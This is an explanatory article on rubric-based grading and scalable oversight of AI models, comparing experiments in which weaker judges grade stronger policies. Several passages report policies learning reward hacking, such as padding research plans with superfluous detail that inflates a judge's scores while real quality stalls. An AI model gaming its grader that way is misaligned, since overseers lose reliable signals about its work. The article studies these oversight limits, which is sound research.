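# Whether rubrics help people oversee AI models stronger than the rubric's authors

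## Rubric grading and models stronger than their graders

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to mark a piece of work. Schools and universities have long used rubrics so that two teachers marking the same essay apply the same standards. AI developers now use them to evaluate and train language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice or long research reports. The grader is usually another language model, which may be less capable than the model it grades. People disagree about whether a rubric can make up for that gap in ability.

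Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which state every criterion as a claim that the grader marks true or false. Most of the training experiments use atomic rubrics. The usual comparison is with rubric-free grading, where the grader reads the whole output and gives it a single mark without a list of criteria.

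### A worked example

Suppose a user writes to a medical chatbot: "I've had a sore throat and a fever for three days. I take carbimazole for my thyroid and I'm allergic to penicillin. A friend has some amoxicillin left over. Can I take it?" A rubric for the reply might have five criteria, the last one negative, meaning that it describes a fault.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on one reply |
|---|---|---|
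| 1. Explains that amoxicillin is a penicillin and tells the user not to take it | +8 | holds |
| 2. Names trouble breathing or swallowing as a reason to seek emergency care | +5 | holds |
| 3. Recommends an examination or throat swab before any antibiotic | +4 | does not hold |
| 4. Asks what happened in the earlier allergic reaction | +3 | holds |
| 5. Gives a dose for another prescription antibiotic without sending the user to a clinician | −5 | holds |

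To turn the verdicts into a score, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalized weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d} |w_k|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of criteria, indexed by $k$, and $|w_k|$ is the absolute value of criterion $k$'s weight $w_k$. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion's description is true of the reply and 0 if it is not. The score $R$ always lies between 0 and 1. A reply gets the weight of a positive criterion by meeting it, and the absolute weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. The reply in the table gets 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 for the positive criteria it meets and nothing on the fifth criterion, so it scores 16/25 = 0.64. If it had left out the dose, it would have scored 21/25 = 0.84.

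Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give a common variant that subtracts the faults and divides by the positive weights alone. The same reply then scores (16 − 5)/20 = 0.55. Both formulas always rank replies to the same question in the same order, but the scores differ. A blank reply scores 0.20 under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, because it avoids the fault, and 0 under the variant. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use no negative weights. They phrase each pitfall as something the answer avoids and set the weights by hand, from 1.0 for an essential criterion down to 0.3 for an optional one.

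All these sums count each criterion independently of the others, an assumption that Dhole and colleagues criticize. In the example, a reply can give a dangerous dose and recover most of the lost points by being thorough elsewhere. Dhole and colleagues instead compile the rubric into a short program, in which a mention of penicillin allergy can trigger its own checks and penalties.

### Three roles, three gaps

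The rubric writer writes the criteria, and the judge (also called the "verifier" or "grader") decides whether each one is met. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model whose outputs the judge grades. In *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five criteria for each question, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged, and the policy was Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three models. In *SIGMA* (2026), one model is both judge and policy. As judge, it receives one criterion per call and is instructed to ignore every other quality of the answer. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote the rubrics.

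Since each role can go to a more or less capable party, three gaps matter.

A rubric writer with less knowledge than the model being graded may leave out of the rubric something the model gets right or something it gets wrong.

The capability gap between the judge and the policy can affect whether the judge's verdicts are correct. The judge can pass a reply on a criterion because it mentions the right topic, even though it doesn't make the required claim (a false pass), or fail a correct reply because the judge can't follow the wording (a false fail).

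The gap between a rubric's writer and its judge affects whether they understand a criterion the same way. Dhole and colleagues give the example of "appropriately recommends urgent care", which is easy to read but leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate. A judge that knows more than the writer also can't make up for a short list of criteria, at least under instructions like those in *SIGMA*, because it can't use its extra knowledge when scoring.

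Researchers can study how well a model writes rubrics separately from how well it applies them. *RubricBench* (2026) compared judges using criteria they generated themselves with judges using human-written criteria. The self-generated criteria led to worse decisions, and extra computation at test time did not eliminate the difference. A model that judges passably can therefore still write poor rubrics, and a bad result from a rubric pipeline does not by itself show whether the fault was in the rubric or in how it was applied.

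### Two senses of "stronger"

A model may be stronger than the rubric writer only in the sense that it gives better answers than the writer would. In that case, the writer can still tell a good answer from a bad one and can say in advance much of what a good one contains. For example, many people can list what they want from a tax adviser even though they couldn't do the adviser's work.

It may also mean that the model's outputs contain merits and faults that the writer would not recognize, even while reading them. The medical example includes such a case. Carbimazole can, rarely, stop the bone marrow from making enough white blood cells. A sore throat with fever is the classic warning sign, so this user needs a blood count the same day. No criterion covers this warning, so the graded reply, which omitted it, would still have scored 0.64 if it had included it.

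A writer who had forgotten about carbimazole would see the point on reading a better reply and could add a sixth criterion, so more reading and revision can reduce this kind of omission. But a writer who never knew about it might mistake the sentence about a blood test for padding or needless alarm, and would also need an independent way to check what the replies say.

### Measuring a model and training it

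When a rubric is used to measure a model, the developer collects the model's answers, has a judge grade them and compares the average with that of another model. The judge's mistakes make the average less accurate, but they do not change the model. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a frozen rubric of this kind, whose verdicts people can audit, and contrasts it with reward models, whose scores are usually passed to an optimizer.

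In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the policy (the model being trained) was Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each question. A stronger model had written a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide, and GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to score the 16 answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each score with the group's average and adjusted the policy's parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The updated policy answered further questions, and the cycle repeated. The policy never saw the rubric during training and was influenced by it only through the scores.

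Developers had already trained models this way in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such training is a special case of their formula, with a single criterion of weight 1, that the answer matches the known solution. In medicine or writing, rubric rewards are interpretable but not deterministically verifiable, as *Autorubric* (2026) notes, so every verdict depends on a judge's reading. Developers have nonetheless applied the method to large models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the systems whose developers used explicit criteria in policy optimization.

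A rubric that works well enough for comparing two finished models may work badly as a training target, because a model in training can learn to raise its score through wording that the judge wrongly credits or faults that no criterion mentions. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the output moves away from the quality the reward was meant to capture. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, rather than learning what the rubric's authors wanted.

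### Scalable oversight

The wider problem is scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after they reach broadly human-level performance. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) distinguishes two reasons supervision can fail. The outputs may be too difficult for any human to assess, or there may be too many for the few competent humans to keep up with. Rubrics can obviously help with volume, since an expert writes the criteria once and a judge applies them thousands of times. Whether they help with difficulty is much less certain.

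By 2026 the question had become practical. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company turns physicians' feedback into rubrics for its health models. It also reports that a separate panel of physicians rated answers from one of these models, GPT-5.5 Instant, above answers by physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, as it did the earlier one described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (April 2026).

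Both comparisons involve a model that answers better than physicians. The panel could still compare the answers and prefer one, so the result is not evidence that the models' answers were better in ways physicians can't recognize.

Supporters of rubrics hold that a good rubric relieves the judge of the hard part of grading, because checking whether a reply warns against amoxicillin is far easier than deciding whether the reply is good. *QUBRIC* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability in applying a given rubric matters, rather than its general capability, so a weaker judge may be able to grade a stronger model.

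Critics answer that a rubric contains only what its authors foresaw, so a strong model can satisfy every item and still fail in ways nobody listed. They think a better judge wouldn't fix this, because it would only apply the same incomplete list more accurately.

Supporters and critics could both be right about the same rubric, because the supporters' claim concerns the gap in ability between the judge and the model being graded, while the critics' concerns the gap between the rubric's writer and that model. If a weak judge and a strong judge closely agree on each criterion, that is good evidence for the supporters' claim but doesn't address the critics'.

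### Why the experiments work by analogy

To discover that a grader made a mistake, an experimenter needs someone who knows better than the grader. If the policy is more capable than everyone available, there is no such person, and failed oversight may look the same as successful oversight.

To get past this obstacle, Bowman and colleagues built their research programme around "sandwiching", a method the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. This is the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that here the experts can assess the result at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice,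 without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

Experiments with rubrics mostly keep the final check but replace the humans with models. Ye and Benton state that a frontier model stands in for the human expert, and that both the policy and the judge that rewards it are much weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues train against one judge, then measure the result with a panel of three others (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which they treat as a stronger reference but not as ground truth.

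| Experiment | Rubric writer | Judge during training | Policy | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o (medicine), o3-mini (science) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as judge; multiple-choice science questions |
| *MatrixReward* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | Four benchmarks, with the training judge again |
| Ye and Benton, short stories | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.1 |
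| Ye and Benton, research plans | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | RubricHub, an existing collection | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Panel of three frontier models |

The policy is not the strongest model in any of these set-ups. The judge and policy are closest in capability in Ye and Benton's work, where both start from the same model. In the other set-ups, the judge is probably more capable than the policy, even where the experimenters deliberately chose a weak judge.

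The analogy holds best for errors of judgment. A judge that wrongly credits a vague sentence from a small model may well do the same for a large one, and a stronger panel can catch the error. The analogy is weaker for merits and faults that nobody recognizes, because a model with seven or eight billion parameters will seldom write anything about medicine that three frontier models cannot assess. An experimenter can approximate this second case by withholding knowledge from the writer or the judge and keeping it for the final check, much as the rubric above omits carbimazole, but someone in the experiment must still have that knowledge.

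## The case that explicit criteria let weak judges grade strong outputs

Supporters of rubrics give four reasons why a weak judge might grade answers that are better than any it could write. Checking an answer is easier than producing one. The rubric gives the judge expert knowledge it lacks. For each criterion, the judge only has to decide a narrow question about one part of the answer. And if the judge's mistakes on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in the total.

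### What a rubric does for a weak judge

Many people who couldn't design a clinical trial can check whether a proposed trial has a control group. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, apply this idea to research plans, whose flaws researchers can often find before anyone runs the experiments. They call the difference in difficulty between writing a plan and checking it a generator-verifier gap. The gap may be small in open-ended work, where finding a subtle flaw can be as hard as writing a sound plan. Goel and colleagues therefore widen it with privileged information, by showing the judge a rubric drawn from a finished paper and hiding that rubric from the model being trained to write plans.

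A rubric can supply knowledge that a judge lacks, as a medical question from the training data of Gunjal and colleagues shows. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, his weight and 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. A judge with little medical knowledge might well accept 780, since the arithmetic is right. But one essential criterion requires the reply to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and a judge can check that without medical knowledge.

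Gunjal and colleagues ask for criteria that a non-expert can apply without looking anything up. Scale AI, where they did the work, describes the human's new role as designing the evaluation criteria. In earlier methods, people labeled which answers they preferred.

Narrow questions also help a judge that knows the subject. To grade a whole reply, a judge must weigh accuracy, completeness and tone at once, and fluent writing can hide an error. With a criterion, the judge checks one claim. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a small judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the criteria and facts from the patient's record, and agreed with trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 items. It also graded larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the annotators checked its verdicts only on GLM-5's answers, so the figure may not hold for the strongest models.

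### When judging errors cancel out

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight, and the judge decides each one correctly 90% of the time, whether the right verdict is a pass or a fail. The standard error of the score, which measures how much it would typically vary if the judge's errors fell differently, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where $p$ is the judge's accuracy, $n$ is the number of criteria and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors in two verdicts on the same reply. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/20}$, or about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single criterion it would be 0.30. So a judge that makes a mistake on one criterion in ten can still give a fairly steady total.

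If the errors correlate at 0.3, the standard error rises to about 0.17, and the 20 criteria reduce the error no more than three independent ones would. Adding more criteria barely helps, because the standard error can't fall below 0.16 at this correlation. HealthBench's rubrics have a median of 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). For a rubric of that length, the standard error is about 0.09 if the errors are independent and 0.18 if they correlate at 0.3.

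This matters when a judge ranks two replies. Suppose one reply really meets 16 of the 20 criteria and the other meets 12. The judge's errors move the average scores towards 0.5, from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.74 and 0.58. If the errors are independent, the better reply gets the higher score about 95% of the time. If the errors within each reply have a correlation of 0.3, that falls to about 74%.

The harm from correlated errors depends on their cause. If the judge is equally harsh on every reply to a question, GRPO removes the harshness when it subtracts the group's average score. If a confident tone makes the judge lenient on many criteria at once, replies with that tone keep their unearned advantage. Even this kind of error can average out over a benchmark with thousands of questions if it affects all the models equally. The averaging argument is weakest in training, because the policy can learn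 to use the tone that makes the judge lenient.

There is little direct evidence about how strongly such errors correlate. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Differences in the physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the pairing of one criterion with one reply. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that few physicians pass or fail everything. But the analysis doesn't separate disagreement over a single criterion from disagreement over a whole reply, and the second would undermine averaging.

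Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges can err mostly in one direction. Three frontier models agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts said that a research plan failed a criterion, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts said that it passed. Some of this gap reflects different standards, because the experts gave credit for imperfect attempts. A longer rubric wouldn't average out a tendency to fail good work, whatever the cause.

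### Small judges in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric makes up for a judge's small size. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions several times, changing the judge each time. In some runs the judge saw a rubric, and in others it rated the answer from 1 to 10 without one.

| Judge during training | Trained policy's score, judge without rubric | Trained policy's score, judge with rubric | Gain in points |
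|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest judge, which was about the same size as the policy, gained the most from the rubric. With a rubric, it also produced a better policy than the 14B and 32B judges did, which is hard to explain except as noise. The gain at 14B was only 0.1 points, and Gunjal and colleagues give no error margins for these runs. The result supports the claim that rubrics help the weakest judges, but most of that support comes from one row of the table.

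A separate test used 3,027 pairs of medical answers. A clinician had approved one answer in each pair, and the other was a copy that the model o3 had deliberately made worse, for instance by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved most. Scale AI concludes that a small judge with a rubric can rival much larger ones. The task was probably easier than grading a strong model, though. The rubric writers worked from reference answers, which were likely the approved answers. If so, each rubric described one of the two texts the judge was comparing.

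The small judges in both tests read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than deciding each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues call this method implicit aggregation. In the main experiments, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, it also did better overall than adding up separate verdicts. So the results are evidence that a rubric can inform a weak judge. They provide little evidence about whether asking narrow questions or averaging errors helps, and because the single rating did better, they count somewhat against both.

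Another set of runs shows how much the rubric's source matters. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy on HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used in training | Score on the held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
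| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

Expert knowledge clearly helped, since the reference answers added 3.9 points to the model-written rubrics. The rubric format also helped. Turning a reference answer into a rubric scored 4.2 points higher than showing the judge the answer itself.

However, expert knowledge explains less of the gain than one might expect. When a 7B model wrote the rubrics without any reference answers, the policy still reached 31.9%, about eight points above training with no rubric. Some of this gain may come from the test, which also uses rubrics, so a policy that learns to cover many points will do well on it whoever wrote the training criteria. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, avoids this problem. Rubric training beat direct rating there by a relative 7%, while the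 largest relative gain on HealthBench was 31%.

### Research plans graded by a copy of the planner

In the study by Goel and colleagues, the judge started out exactly as capable as the policy, so if the training worked, the policy would become better than its judge.

1. Llama-4-Maverick read a published paper and picked out up to three insights. For each one it wrote a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference solution.
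2. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to 10 criteria and kept the best set from each paper. For machine learning this produced 6,872 training goals.
3. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote eight plans for each goal. It could reason at any length beforehand, but the plan itself had to fit within 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the untrained policy judged the plans, with the rubric and the reference solution in view. It listed a plan's weaknesses, then went through the criteria and named any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke.
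5. The reward was the share of criteria for which the judge named no broken guideline, minus 1 if the plan was over the limit. GRPO then updated the policy.

The grader uses the seven guidelines to check whether the plan does everything the criterion requires, gives specific details, has no overlooked flaws, justifies its choices, avoids needless cost and effort, raises no ethical problems and fits with the rest of the plan. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because their early runs produced much longer plans. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and language-model judges tend to favour length anyway.

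Llama-4-Maverick, the main rubric writer, was weaker than the policy at the task. A panel of three frontier models judged that its own plans for computer-science goals met 13.7% of the criteria, compared with 31.7% for the untrained policy's plans. It could write useful criteria because it had access to the finished paper. This is good evidence that access to the right information can make up for a lack of ability, although Claude, which chose the final criteria, performed about as well as the untrained policy.

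Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the untrained model's. In the 33 cases where all three experts agreed on a winner, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan, though that figure doesn't measure how much the rubrics left out.

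In smaller runs, Goel and colleagues trained a 4B policy and used Claude Sonnet 4 to measure the share of criteria that its plans met. The untrained model scored 12.0%. It scored 21.7% after training with a 4B judge and 23.3% with a 30B judge, even though the 30B run was twice as long. The much larger judge added little, as supporters of rubrics would predict.

The best run, which used the larger judge and dropped a penalty for drifting from the original model, reached 29.7%. This fell to 20.9% without the rubrics drawn from papers, and to 19.8% without the general guidelines, when the judge decided only whether the plan addressed each criterion. The last result counts against the argument that narrow questions let weak judges grade strong outputs. A weak judge may find it easy to say whether a plan mentions a control experiment, but training on that kind of question alone worked poorly.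 The judge also had to decide whether the experiment was any good, which takes some of the general judgment that the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

There were signs that the policy was learning to raise its judge's scores without improving the plans. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but Claude's stopped rising after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the judge's scores. The judge also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as decreasingly so. Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to choose when to stop, and took the model from step 100.

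Training made even this model's plans somewhat more complicated. The experts preferred them for feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary complexity, only 36.4% of the time, and for clarity 43.7% of the time. They still preferred the plans overall, so the training had also made them more useful.

The evidence from other fields is weaker. No human experts checked the plans for medical research or for a broad set of preprints. On these plans, the frontier models' rubric grades showed relative gains of 12–22% for the trained model. When asked simply which plan was better, Claude chose the untrained model's plans in about 70% of these comparisons, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the trained model's. Claude's result shouldn't count for much, since its choices on machine-learning plans matched the experts' only half the time.

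The study shows that a judge can improve a policy beyond the judge's own level, at least for a while. But Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to decide when to stop training. They note that a developer training a frontier model would have no stronger model to use and would need human experts instead.

### HealthBench and physicians

HealthBench comes closer to the situation the theory is about, because the models outscored members of the profession that wrote its criteria. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2025. 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 was the judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024, physicians working alone scored lowest but could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians, who could no longer improve these models'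 scores by editing their answers. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the format may have favoured the models.

One reading of the HealthBench results is that people can write criteria that distinguish between models more capable than they are. OpenAI reports scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. On a harder subset, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 31.6%, so the criteria still separated the models. The judge, GPT-4.1, was probably also weaker than the best model it graded, since o3 had been trained to reason at length and GPT-4.1 had not. It is also quite plausible that physicians can list points in a rubric that they might leave out of their own replies.

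The other reading is that the comparison covers only what the rubric writers listed. An edit that no criterion covers, such as adding the carbimazole warning to the sore-throat reply, earns no points, so "could not improve the answers" means that the physicians could not improve the scores. *GAPS* (2025) also objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their points without stating the evidence behind them, so the ranking partly reflects their priorities.

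The scores are consistent with both readings. The first explains why the benchmark remains useful for comparing models on known requirements. Because the second is also possible, a model's scoring higher than physicians is only limited evidence that it gives better medical advice.

Judge errors add some uncertainty but don't decide between them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 examples and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested other judges on 52 cases and found that physicians agreed with each other more than with the judges.

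OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, gave the physicians better conditions. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. About a third came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have helped the physicians. They also had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder reports that they scored 43.7, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 and not far below GPT-5.4 at 48.1. GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which adds a clinical search tool, scored 59.0. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark adjusts scores for answer length, so the lead is less likely to come from length alone. The physicians' answers were still graded only against listed criteria.

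Doctors can also compare answers without a rubric for each case. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems to 620 real clinical questions, without knowing which system had written which. They judged the answers on broad qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. A physician doing this can give credit for a good point that nobody listed in advance, if they recognize that it is good.

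## The objection that a rubric holds only what its authors foresaw

The objection rests on three premises: a criterion gets into a rubric only if someone thought of it, stronger models write answers unlike those the rubric's author has seen, and a judge told to follow a list disregards everything else. If all three hold, rubric scores become less informative as models improve. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies rubrics for legal work, makes the central point that an evaluator can't apply a criterion that its rubric doesn't contain.

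### Faults that pass and merits that don't count

An incomplete rubric can pass an answer despite a fault that no criterion covers. It can also give no credit for a merit that nobody foresaw, or even deduct points for it if a criterion assumes a different approach. No criterion covered the carbimazole warning, for example, so an answer would lose no points for omitting it and gain none for including it.

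*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented spreadsheet task to illustrate a fault that a rubric can miss. A user asks for a column of totals and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric checks whether the column exists, whether the totals are right and whether the other sheets are unchanged. One model writes formulas, while another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. Both get full marks for the totals, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as the user edits a figure.

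The opposite error appears in one of their real cases. A user wanted typed-in values in a financial workbook replaced with formulas, and a model replaced one value with a link to another cell that held the same value. The benchmark's automatic checker, which compares cells with a reference workbook, counted the link as an unwanted change and failed the work.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes two scoring errors that rubrics can cause when used to grade code. If a rubric omits a requirement, a patch that violates that requirement loses no points, even when the judge applies every written criterion correctly. A rubric can also take points from a valid solution by demanding a detail that the task left open.

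A rubric can also reward the worse answer. In a case from *RubricBench*, a user asked for a calculation without giving all the necessary figures. The human-written rubric favoured the response that asked for clarification. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured a response that had made up a rate of 3%.

### Criteria that people discover while reading

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. People recognize faces and ride bicycles without being able to state the rules they follow. If judging quality is partly like this, an expert's rubric will leave out things that the same expert would notice when reading an answer.

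*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in an early study of nine practitioners who built products with language models. The practitioners used a tool to write criteria and grade how well GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift.

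However, not all of the drift came from noticing something new. Two participants began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, then required this of only most names after seeing the model's output. The study can't show whether they realized their first rule was too strict or lowered their standard to fit the model.

The participants could also surely have done the tweet task themselves, so people fail to foresee criteria even when the model is weaker than they are. But the participants recognized the faults once they read the outputs, and people can't count on doing that with a much stronger model.

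Other evidence suggests that people and models can write down quite a lot in advance. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Chen and colleagues describe ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research reports whose human writers spent more than 2,800 hours on over 2,500 criteria. About 39% of these criteria cover things users expect but never ask for. People can therefore sometimes list tacit expectations, though doing so takes a lot of work.

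### Do stronger models go further beyond the list?

Chen and colleagues cite a theorem from the 2025 paper *CARMO* as a fundamental limit of fixed rubrics. For any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. For example, quality might depend entirely on something that varies independently of every criterion.

The theorem proves that such a measure exists, but not that it resembles anything people care about. It also concerns one set of criteria used across many tasks, whereas most rubrics in the training experiments are written separately for each question, which is close to the remedy the survey recommends.

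A simple model gives a better idea of how the problem could grow. Suppose an answer's true quality is the sum of a listed part, which the rubric measures perfectly, and an unlisted part that varies independently of it. Then the correlation between the rubric score and true quality is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_U^2}}$$

where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_U$ are the standard deviations of the listed and unlisted parts across the answers being compared. If the two parts vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. Now suppose that models improve until nearly every answer meets nearly every criterion, and $\sigma_L$ falls to a fifth of $\sigma_U$. The correlation drops to 0.20.

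Once stronger models satisfy a rubric's criteria, most of the remaining differences between their answers are in things the rubric doesn't list, so the critics' argument holds even if the models do nothing strange. Models hadn't reached that point on HealthBench when OpenAI released it, since the best one scored only about 60%.

There is little direct evidence on whether stronger models also produce more unforeseen faults. Hasanbeig and colleagues came close to testing this. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric for each of 259 spreadsheet tasks, seeing only the request and the original workbook. It then judged the work of three models: itself, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. It passed 42.6% of the 312 outputs that were clearly wrong according to the benchmark's reference workbooks. With different rubrics, whose writer also saw how the reference solution changed the workbook, the same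 judge passed 29.5%. Better information for the rubric writer therefore prevented many of the false passes, but far from all.

The first rubric's false-pass rate on Astra's wrong outputs alone was 46–49% across three gradings. This is slightly higher than for the three models together, as critics would expect, but the difference could easily be chance. Astra got 105 of the 259 tasks wrong, about the same share as the other two models. It may be the most capable of the three in general, but it wasn't on these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the graded model is better at the work than the rubric writer.

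The same study suggests that seeing more varied answers helps expose gaps in a rubric. When Hasanbeig and colleagues compared attempts from all three models, they revised the rubrics for 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. Reviewing models audited 19 of these revisions and judged that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 cases, an error that can make a model lose points for a correct answer. But agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since some of the revised rubrics accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

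### Reports that omit an unforeseen exposure

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when an answer omits something that the rubric's author didn't know about. They invented 12 cloud computing environments, with problems such as exposed storage, leaked secrets and open management ports. Each came with an inventory of its true settings, including two planted security problems and several minor issues that a report could leave out. The researchers constructed security reports on each environment, some correct and others with a single flaw, such as a missed or invented problem.

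In the storage environment, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and the account that held it kept no access logs. The hand-written rubric had six criteria, including whether the report identified both problems and whether it avoided claiming exposures that didn't exist. A report had to meet all six to pass.

To create an unforeseen omission, Asgari and colleagues later added a line to the inventory. The judge could see it, but the rubric's author could not. The line recorded that a backup account still accepted shared access keys more than a year old. A report that was correct under the old inventory now left out a real exposure. Each environment had one such report.

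The table compares the hand-written rubric with a second one that contained an open coverage criterion, which asks whether anything else important is missing. The judges were three Claude models from Anthropic, from the smallest to the largest.

| Judge | Hand-written: correct reports passed | Hand-written: unforeseen omissions caught | With open criterion: correct reports passed | With open criterion: unforeseen omissions caught |
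|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 0% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 97.2% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | 97.2% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

With the hand-written rubric, all three judges caught all 60 reports with planted flaws and none of the 12 unforeseen omissions. The largest judge did no better than the smallest, as critics would predict. None of the graded models was stronger than the judges. The experimenters created the knowledge gap by withholding information from the rubric writer.

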